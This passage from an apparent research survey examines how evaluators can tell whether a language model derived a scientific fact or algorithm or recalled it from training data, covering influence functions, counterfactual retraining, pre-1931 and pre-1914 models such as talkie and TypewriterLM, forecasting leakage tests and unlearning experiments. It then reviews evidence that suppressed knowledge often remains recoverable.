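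The rankings are also unreliable for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues took the facts that their filtered models had lost and checked whether influence functions could find the sentences responsible. With the best of three approximations, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both parts of the fact. Another approximation did about as well, but 66% of its top ten mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. A high-ranking page about Kepler's life may therefore have nothing to do with how the model learned the law.

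Influence functions may be more useful for finding premises that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical constructions in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each one, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models without the selected sentences. For every construction, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. An evaluator could likewise use influence functions to list possible premises, then retrain without them to see whether they matter.

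### When removing a source changes nothing

A comparison model may give the same answer as the original. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found that this becomes more common in image generators as the training data grows. They removed one unit of data at a time, which could be a single image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist, and regenerated the picture from the same random starting point. They measured whether the picture depended on a particular source by the largest change that any removal caused.

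MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains that earlier researchers relied on approximations because retraining a model for every removal would have cost too much. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator from several parts, trained each part separately on a different selection of the data, and averaged their outputs. To remove an artist exactly, they switched off every part trained on that artist's work. There are 924 ways to choose six parts out of twelve, so twelve parts are enough to give each of 744 artists a different set of six. After one artist's six parts are switched off, every other artist still has at least one working part that was trained on their work.

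They built 24 such generators, each trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a generator had trained on, the less any removal changed its pictures, a pattern they call attribution decay. They also found it when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small datasets, and when they removed the same proportion of the data each time. With simple black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures didn't change at all, whichever unit they removed.

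Dai and Gifford suspect that large datasets contain the same useful features many times over, so other images can replace any they remove. Since the repetition is in the data, they expect the same effect in other kinds of models, though they tested only image generators. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) includes an example from Dai. A generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other images.

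If a model's answer stays the same after it is retrained without a source, this shows only that the model didn't need that source. Deleting every textbook chapter on Kepler's law may change nothing because lecture notes, exam solutions and program code also contain it. The evaluator should then search more widely, remove a larger group of documents and retrain. If accuracy keeps falling as the group grows, the model was recalling the law from the additional documents. If accuracy levels off once the searches stop finding new statements of the law, then falls when the evaluator also removes the premises, derivation is the better explanation. Dai and Gifford's finding of attribution decay doesn't rule out this approach, because it concerns single sources, not large groups.

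### Cheaper comparisons

Training comparison models is practical at a small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments took 1,730 hours on single graphics processors, including failed runs. But their models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, while most of the K2-Horizon models trained on about 4,000 times as many. Few developers would repeat a run of that size four times to explain one answer.

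The usual solution is to train small models on the same filtered data. Their results don't transfer directly, because larger models are better at both recalling rare facts and reasoning. A small model might score 5% in all four conditions, and we would learn nothing about the large one. Training several sizes and looking for a trend is more informative. If removing the premises lowers the score by 2 points in the smallest model, 9 in one ten times as large and 24 in one a hundred times as large, the full-sized model probably derives even more of its answers.

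An evaluator can also repeat only part of the training. The method in *Rewriting History* starts from a saved copy of a partly trained model, edits the documents that came next in training, and reruns only that stretch. This suits a fact that entered the data late, for instance through synthetic text. It can't remove anything the model learned before the copy was saved.

Another option is to train on text from before the discovery, which avoids having to find every statement of the fact.

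Token-level filtering makes it easier to remove statements of a fact while keeping its premises. If a textbook chapter explains circular motion and states Kepler's law in its last paragraph, a document-level filter would delete the whole chapter, while a token-level filter can remove the law and leave the explanation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested both methods for removing medicine while trying to keep biology. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering whole documents slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of only about 30, far less than filtering tokens did. Among models equally weak in medicine, the token-filtered ones were also stronger in biology.

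The researchers tried two versions of the filtering. In one, the model could still read the filtered tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder. The placeholder is safer for testing derivation, because a model that reads the law as context may still learn something about it from the sentences that follow. Neither version helps if the classifier fails to recognise a statement of the law.

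A single training run can produce both models if some of the parameters can be removed afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for the subject they wanted to remove. Text labelled as belonging to the subject could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off when training on text labelled as safe, and let unlabelled text change all the weights. After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removed most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

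In a test with English and Spanish stories, this method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did when some of the Spanish text had no label. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, removing biology this way slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. An evaluator could compare the model before and after the removal. Both versions would have the same random seed and document order, so chance differences between training runs wouldn't affect the comparison.

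The method has so far removed whole subjects, and it may not work for a single law of physics. An evaluator using it could also mistake derivation for recall. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which is why the method works well despite missing labels. But if a model works out Kepler's law during training from unlabelled text about gravity, it may store the conclusion in the reserved weights too. Switching those weights off would then erase the law even though the model had derived it.

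## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

A cutoff date can withhold a discovery without a filter that recognises every statement of it, because no document written before the discovery can state it. Dijkstra published his algorithm in 1959, so training data from before 1931 can't contain it in any wording or language. If a model trained only on that data still writes the algorithm, and the prompt didn't reveal it, the model either derived it or, for a short enough answer, guessed it.

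Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover known breakthroughs.

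The cutoff year determines which premises the model has read. By 1911, Einstein had published the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would start partway to general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that finding such starting assumptions is the hard part. On this view, a current language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions. The argument is based on the history of physics rather than an experiment, and a 1911 cutoff would test only part of it because the model would already have the equivalence principle.

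Disguising the discovery and asking an ordinary model would be much cheaper but less reliable. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test with three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with real names and 48% with made-up ones, while guessing would give 50%. But the model still chose relativity in all 12 trials that disguised it, because the formula is recognisable from its algebra.

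### talkie-1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie-1930, the largest model of this kind that they knew of, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

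For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on recent web pages. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Comparing the two models is less informative than a counterfactual training run, because their training texts differ in style, subjects and quality as well as in the discoveries made since 1930.

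Software has to transcribe old text from scanned pages, and its mistakes make the text much less useful for training. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software built on AI models makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, which the cutoff is meant to exclude.

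One experiment tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write programs in Python, a language from 1991. The researchers put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, but the old-text models improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

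Levine and colleagues suggest that the model's decoder shows an understanding of inverse functions. The model certainly didn't recall the decoder from a Python manual. But the prompt supplied everything except one character, and a model that copies an example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made that change with how often it made equally small but wrong ones would help separate the two explanations.

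### Surprise at later events

To check that the cutoff worked, the researchers measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured surprise as in membership inference, but in bits per byte (roughly, per letter) instead of per token, which allows comparisons between models that split words differently. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

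This suggests that most later text is missing, but not that all of it is. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked whether a second world war was coming, this model answered that it was unlikely. An evaluator who relied on that answer alone would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the war.

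The leaks got past a filter that checked each document for anachronistic phrases. Such a filter has to catch modern books catalogued under the wrong date and old books with a modern introduction or footnotes.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their website still described it as future work. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

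### TypewriterLM and the dates of serials

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions against leaks. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits.

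The test covered 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The model's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Part of the rise may be unrelated to the events, because the test also scored the year, and a number like 1964 is unusual in text from before 1914.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain each event and give its year. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer correctly, and the same model graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient one required only the detail. These are the results for the fine-tuned versions:

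| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, lenient | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low scores on later events are less reassuring if the models recall little of their training text. TypewriterLM met the lenient standard for 7 of the 1,168 events after its cutoff. If it recalls only a fifth of the events its training text covers, those 7 suggest that the text covers about 35 later events. The real number could be higher, since events mentioned on only a few stray pages are harder to learn, or lower, if some of the details were lucky guesses.

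The researchers traced two leaks to a mistake in their use of library dates. The library's main date for a book is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it can be the year the series began, so volumes printed long after 1913 passed the filter. TypewriterLM generated the statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably based on the journal of the US House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789.

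The match for Czechoslovakia isn't exact, since the volume dates the declaration to October 18 and the model answered November 27. The model may have learned the fact from another volume or recalled the day incorrectly. The researchers couldn't find a source for a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

Date errors affected other projects too. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model "includes some post-1900 data", and its developer trained a stricter version. An evaluator can catch many such errors by searching the training data for words that didn't exist before the cutoff and checking the date of each volume rather than of each series.

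### Leaks that enter after pretraining

A model trained on old books continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it. Ordinary fine-tuning data would teach it modern facts and habits. Levine and colleagues instead fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers made from old books such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then trained it to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, like a modern website.

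A judge could pass on a discovery in the same way. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Suppose a model with a 1911 cutoff offers two explanations, an unseen planet and a flaw in Newton's law. A modern judge may prefer the second, which is now known to be right. After enough such choices, the model will favour the right answer even though no training document states it. Levine and colleagues used the judge to improve how well talkie followed instructions, so this risk was probably small for physics. Still, an evaluator testing for derivation should keep questions related to the discovery out of this stage.

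Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern wording out of the answers in their fine-tuning data. Every number and every word, apart from common words such as "the" and "this", had to appear in the historical passage the answer came from. A program rejected answers that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for about 288,000 more answers. A modern model still selected which examples to keep, so some modern influence remains.

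They also built their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers give frequent words their own tokens, so one built from modern text has tokens for words that didn't exist in 1913. These extra tokens probably leak little, because a model learns nothing about a token that never occurs in its training text. The extra tokens may do more harm by making the model worse at reading questions that contain those words.

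Fine-tuning also affects how well an evaluator can detect leaks. It raised the share of pre-cutoff events for which talkie met the strict standard from 2.9% to 34.5%, and raised its lenient score on later events from 0.3% to 0.9%. Most of the increase probably came from learning to answer questions, so the leak test should use the fine-tuned model.

### How forecasting researchers measure leakage

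Researchers can test current models in a similar way, using events that happened after the models' training data ends. Forecasting researchers often use backtesting, which means asking a model to predict events whose outcomes the researchers already know. If the training data contains the outcome, the model may recall it instead of forecasting. To check for this leakage, researchers usually compare the model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, and treat a better score before the cutoff as a sign of leakage.

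*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have read the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 on a scale that compares the model's error with that of human forecasters, because they knew more about the period near their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, so telling them apart requires information from outside the test.

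They propose two methods. One uses the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further from the training data, while recall of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there is a sign of leakage. The other uses a second model that can't have read any of the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate:

leakage = (tested model's error after cutoff − before) − (second model's error after cutoff − before).

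Error means (P − Y)², where P is the predicted probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the tested model's average error rises from 0.14 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the second model's rises from 0.17 to 0.21. The leakage is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the tested model's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. The correction depends on the choice of second model. Zhang and Stadie found that using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo made the main model they tested look more contaminated than using a well-matched model did.

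Even a faint memory can improve a score a lot. If a forecast made without any memory of the outcome gives 40% to an event that happens, its squared error is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts that error by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the error.

To test the methods, the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same except that only one copy's stated the outcomes. Training on an outcome once reduced that copy's error by about 0.01 compared with the other's, and training on it 64 times reduced it by 0.063. The jump method identified the correct date for the leak but estimated its size as 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. This was partly because most of the planted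 documents reported that something hadn't happened, so the model became biased towards predicting "no". That bias made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the jump larger.

Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. They found it by comparing GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that could have been chance. For several other models, the apparent leakage was no longer significant after correction, though the test could have missed small leaks.

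### Names that didn't exist yet

A question can also contain terms introduced after the cutoff. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions for CUSP, a forecasting test described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They removed any acronym or method name that an advance had introduced, because it could give the method away. The same rule would keep "photon" out of a question for a model with a 1905 cutoff, because physicists adopted the word in the 1920s.

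They also dated each natural science paper by its earliest record in several databases, including collections of preprints, which scientists post before journal publication. A model's training data could include a preprint posted months before the journal's date. Historical tests need the same care, because a lecture or letter may describe a discovery years before the famous paper does.

CUSP also shows how much answer options help a model that can't have read the answer. On advances made after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done.

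### Weak models and questioners who know the answer

With a date cutoff, evaluators don't have to judge which documents state the withheld fact. The main weakness is that there isn't much old text. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, about 1/400 as many as most K2-Horizon models. On the harder part of a grade-school science test, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, talkie 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, 51.6%. A model that does this poorly on school science will fail to derive general relativity whether or not the theory follows from the physics of 1911.

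Modern wording makes models trained on old text look somewhat weaker than they are. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday reasoning questions in the style of around 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, also found that scores depend on the question format. The unmodified talkie did best in every category when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers. But when models had to write answers, the fine-tuned talkie scored 23 on knowledge of the period and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.

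Because of this weakness, success is much more informative than failure. The evaluator should ask the model for each premise and check that it can derive something easier from them. If it can't, its failure to make the discovery is not evidence about whether the discovery was derivable.

Success is harder to interpret if the questioner knew which clues to give the model. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, gave a model trained on text from before 1900 the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the model occasionally gave a promising answer, such as the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, although the thought experiment already contained one of Einstein's main premises.

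Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained with reinforcement learning on how observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict nineteenth-century physics. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which required a new theory, but this model's training included that information. To find out how much such hints matter, an evaluator could mix in false leads such as N-rays, which a French physicist reported as a new form of radiation in 1903 and which others soon showed didn't exist. If a model proposes a revolution in physics to explain N-rays as readily as it does for the photoelectric effect, it is following the questioner's lead.

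## Suppressing a fact in a trained model and asking for it again

Retraining a large model without a fact costs more than most evaluators can afford, and models trained only on old text are too weak to derive much. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute. The evaluator takes a finished model that knows the fact, trains it a little further so that it stops stating the fact, and then gives it a problem that requires the fact. If the model produces the fact again, it may have derived it, or it may have recalled it, because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

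### Training a model to forget an algorithm

Zhao and colleagues ran the kind of test Yang proposed on 20 well-known algorithms. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B, which write long reasoning traces, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't. They trained a separate copy of each model for each algorithm, 60 copies in all.

In the first stage, each copy learned to respond that it didn't know its algorithm. To get natural-sounding examples, the researchers took questions such as "What is the core principle behind Dijkstra's algorithm?", replaced the name with a random string, and recorded the original model's puzzled replies. Then they put the real name back, which gave them about 3,000 examples per algorithm.

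The second stage used reinforcement learning. The copy answered 40 to 60 questions related to its algorithm, 16 times each, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. This all-or-nothing reward follows Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

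advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers earn the reward, those four each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others each have −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, which is why the first stage was necessary. The researchers also made every answer start with "Okay, I remember it:", so that the copy couldn't succeed just by learning to open with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary maths and programming exercises to preserve its other skills.

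Afterwards, they asked each copy roughly 50 test questions. On average, 90 to 96% of the answers revealed nothing about the algorithm, depending on the model. Dijkstra's algorithm was the least forgotten in all three models, and 18 to 28% of the answers about it still revealed something.

### Which algorithms came back

Each copy then had to invent its algorithm to solve a programming task. It made 128 attempts at each of three hint levels, spread over eight versions of the task. Each attempt could last up to 20 rounds, in which the copy ran code, submitted a program and, if the program failed, wrote itself a diagnosis of the error. A program passed if it gave the right output on every test and took at most a tenth of a second longer than a reference program.

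The researchers also read every program that passed. One task was to find the item that fills more than half of a list. A program from Gemma-4-12B checked 64 entries chosen by a fixed formula. This nearly always works, but someone who knows the formula could write a list on which it fails. The researchers didn't count the program because the task required a method that works on every list.

| Model | Hint | Algorithms rebuilt at least once | Average success | Average success before unlearning |
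|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 50% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| | General | 65% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| | Step by step | 100% | 72.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 30% | 6.6% | 38.0% |
| | General | 45% | 13.3% | 39.6% |
| | Step by step | 80% | 46.6% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 55% | 35.2% | 80.3% |
| | General | 70% | 40.5% | 83.3% |
| | Step by step | 100% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

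No model rebuilt nine of the algorithms without hints, but some models may be able to, since a model that succeeds 2.3% of the time would fail all 128 attempts in about one in 20 experiments. Some of the failures also weren't caused by unlearning, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking never produced Strassen's method without hints even before unlearning.

Two short algorithms show how much the results depended on the central idea. Kadane's algorithm finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. It goes through the list once and tracks the best sum ending at the current number, starting afresh whenever the earlier numbers would lower it. For 3, −5, 4, 2, these sums are 3, −2, 4 and 6, and the largest, 6, is the answer. After unlearning, the three models rebuilt the algorithm without a hint in 83 to 98% of attempts.

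The Boyer–Moore majority vote is the standard solution to the task that Gemma-4-12B tried to solve by sampling. It also goes through the list once, keeping a candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter reaches zero, the next item becomes the candidate. Each mismatch cancels one item against a different one, so an item that makes up more than half the list can't be cancelled out completely. The program is about as short as Kadane's, but no model found it without a hint. A general hint raised success to at most 5.5%, and step-by-step instructions raised it to between 44% and 100%.

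Zhao and colleagues compared their results with difficulty ratings from a programming website. The models rebuilt all of the 12 algorithms rated easy except majority vote, and none of the six rated harder. Majority vote is easy to program for someone who knows the trick, so such ratings may be a poor measure of how hard an algorithm is to think of.

Feedback helped the model succeed more often, but not on any additional algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without a diagnosis of its errors, 30.1% with its own diagnosis and 36.6% with one from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it rebuilt half of the algorithms in each case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was instructed not to mention the solution, but its diagnoses may still have contained clues because it hadn't forgotten the algorithms. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026),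 coaching from another model likewise restored some but not all of the suppressed knowledge.

### Blocking the algorithm's name

Zhao and colleagues also tried blocking the algorithm's name without any training, by setting the probability of every token that could begin it to zero. The models still produced misspellings such as "Dijsktra" and "DJikstra", so the researchers extended the list of blocked tokens in up to three rounds.

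They did this with four models, including the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Average success without hints fell by 23 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote Euclid's method for finding common divisors every time. Its success with Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest stretch of text that reads the same backwards, fell from 94.5% to 18%.

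The researchers conclude that the models use the name as a cue to retrieve the rest of the algorithm. Alternatively, blocking the tokens may have disrupted the models' reasoning. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the 42 blocked tokens in Qwen3-4B-Thinking included the single letters "d" and "f", the word "Short" and the names of several related algorithms. A model that can't write these may have trouble naming its variables or comparing approaches.

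Results on other tests suggest that both explanations are partly right. With names blocked, the two smaller models' scores on competition maths fell by 9 and 15 points, so their reasoning had suffered. The two larger models' scores fell by only 0.2 points, yet their success with the algorithms dropped by 18 and 21 points. A lost cue is the better explanation for the larger models, although competition maths may not need the blocked words. Blocking an equal number of equally common tokens unrelated to the name would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

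### Is the success rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent the algorithm. Their reasoning is that any leftover memory can only help, so a model that had never seen the algorithm would do no better. But unlearning may also stop a model from deriving things it otherwise could:

success rate = rate of derivation without the training + successes from leftover memory − derivations that the training prevented.

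The success rate is an upper bound on the model's ability to derive the fact only if leftover memory adds at least as many successes as the suppression training prevents. Suppose a model could derive an algorithm in 40% of attempts, but the training prevents half of these derivations and leftover memory adds 5 points. The measured rate is then 25%, below the model's real ability.

One successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm by Qwen3-4B-Thinking shows signs of leftover memory. In the first round, the model gave up. In the third, it submitted a slower algorithm that it still remembered, which exceeded the time limit. In the fourth, it wrote that it could meet the limit "if we don't use a heap" and instead scanned all the unprocessed towns for the nearest one. A heap is a data structure that quickly finds the smallest item in a collection, and textbooks usually present Dijkstra's algorithm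 with one. The model may have been remembering the textbook version and modifying it.

The task also helped the models, because they could infer from a stated time limit, like the "O(N²)" for Dijkstra's algorithm, that a fast method exists. For Strassen's method, the target was O(n^(log₂ 7)) steps. Multiplying two matrices by splitting each into quarters ordinarily takes eight smaller multiplications, but a model could infer from the 7 in the target that seven are enough, which Strassen had to discover. None of the models found the seven products even with this clue.

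However, the training punished derivation directly. The judge withheld the reward whenever an answer correctly described the algorithm's central step, even if the model "presented [it] as a fresh derivation". Some training questions also resembled the later task, including one that asked how to find the shortest path when no road has a negative length. The equivalent for Kepler's law would be to ask how a planet's orbital period depends on its distance from the Sun and to punish the model for working it out.

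A failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm fits this explanation. In the tenth round, the model considered the algorithm's central idea, processing towns in order of their current distance, but dismissed it as belonging to Prim's algorithm, a method for connecting all the towns with the least total length of road. It returned to the slower algorithm and, in the last round, suggested that the time limit might be a mistake. The model may have learned to avoid the idea or may just have confused two similar algorithms.

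### What the hints show

Zhao and colleagues use the hints to answer the worry that unlearning had damaged the models. With step-by-step instructions, average success after unlearning came within 12 points of the original models' success, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct even did slightly better than before. The models were therefore still able and willing to write most of the programs. (The lead of Qwen3-4B-Instruct is less certain than it looks. All its success rates at this level are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 attempts per algorithm instead of 128.)

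This only partly answers the worry, because step-by-step instructions supply the idea and so can't show whether the training stopped the models from thinking of it. For Strassen's method, the instructions listed all seven products, and the model only had to turn the formulas into code. A general hint leaves more for the model to work out, and with that kind of hint the two thinking models were still about 40 points below their original success rates.

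For some algorithms, even the full instructions didn't help much. Before unlearning, Gemma-4-12B correctly followed the instructions for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight, in 93% of attempts. Afterwards, it did so in 6%. Either the training had impaired its ability to carry out the procedure, or the original model had been relying on memory even when given the instructions. Removing the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, did broader damage, lowering the same model's score on competition maths from 82% to 53%.

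An evaluator could measure avoidance separately by inventing a puzzle that the model can't have read about but usually solves, training the model not to discuss the solution, and then setting the puzzle again. This would show how many derivations this kind of training prevents. Name blocking is a rougher check that also works without training the model to avoid anything. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B never produced Stoer–Wagner, either after unlearning or with only the name blocked, so avoidance is probably not the only reason they failed after unlearning.

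### Removed or only hidden

A model that no longer states a fact may still contain it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes behavioural suppression, where the model stops giving the answer to ordinary questions, from weakening the knowledge inside the model, where partial recovery may still be possible. Most recent evidence suggests that common unlearning methods leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model.

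Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed a score for how much is left. It needs three models: one that knows the fact, one that never saw it, and the unlearned one. The researchers run the first model on a question but replace its internal state at one layer with the state from one of the other two. Then they measure how far the log probability of the correct answer falls:

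depth = Σ (fall with the unlearned model's state) / Σ (fall with the never-trained model's state).

The sums run over the layers where the never-trained model's state makes a clear difference, and each layer's ratio is kept between 0 and 1. At one layer in one case, the never-trained model's state lowered the log probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's state lowered it by 0.30, so that layer scored 0.23. A total of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model has no more of it than a model that never saw the fact.

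Lee and colleagues tested 150 unlearned versions of a small Llama model on facts about invented authors. A version trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.076, while the best-ranked versions from the seven other methods scored between 0.52 and 0.87. Only two of those seven exceeded 0.77, the threshold that best separated models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't. The low score matters for the algorithm experiment because its first stage also taught models to say they didn't know. The second stage may have made the models forget more thoroughly, but Zhao and colleagues tested forgetting only by asking questions.

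Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, read hidden answers directly from a model's internal state by training small decoders to turn the state at each layer into text. One unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's stag party, while the decoder for one of its last layers gave the correct year, 2005. They argue mathematically that training can leave the part of the state that holds the fact unchanged but make the model's last step, which converts the state into word probabilities, ignore that part.

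Suppressed facts also come back when the question changes. Paul and colleagues trained an OLMo model to forget claims from computer science papers using one set of questions. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on different questions about the same claims. When they used a stronger treatment to make a Llama model forget medical claims, the forgetting did spread to different questions, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 65% to 47%. Qian and colleagues often recovered suppressed facts by sampling several answers or storing the weights less precisely, neither of which gives the model any new information. Pal (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice tests often overstate how well unlearning has worked.

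Some of the evidence may exaggerate the problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests teach the model the removed material again and then count this as recovery. For example, Reisizadeh and colleagues report that one model's score for reproducing news articles fell from 56 to 0.3 after unlearning, then rose to 42 after brief further training on part of the removed material. Some of that rise may be new learning. This objection doesn't apply to tests that change the question or store the weights less precisely.

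### Recovered answers as evidence

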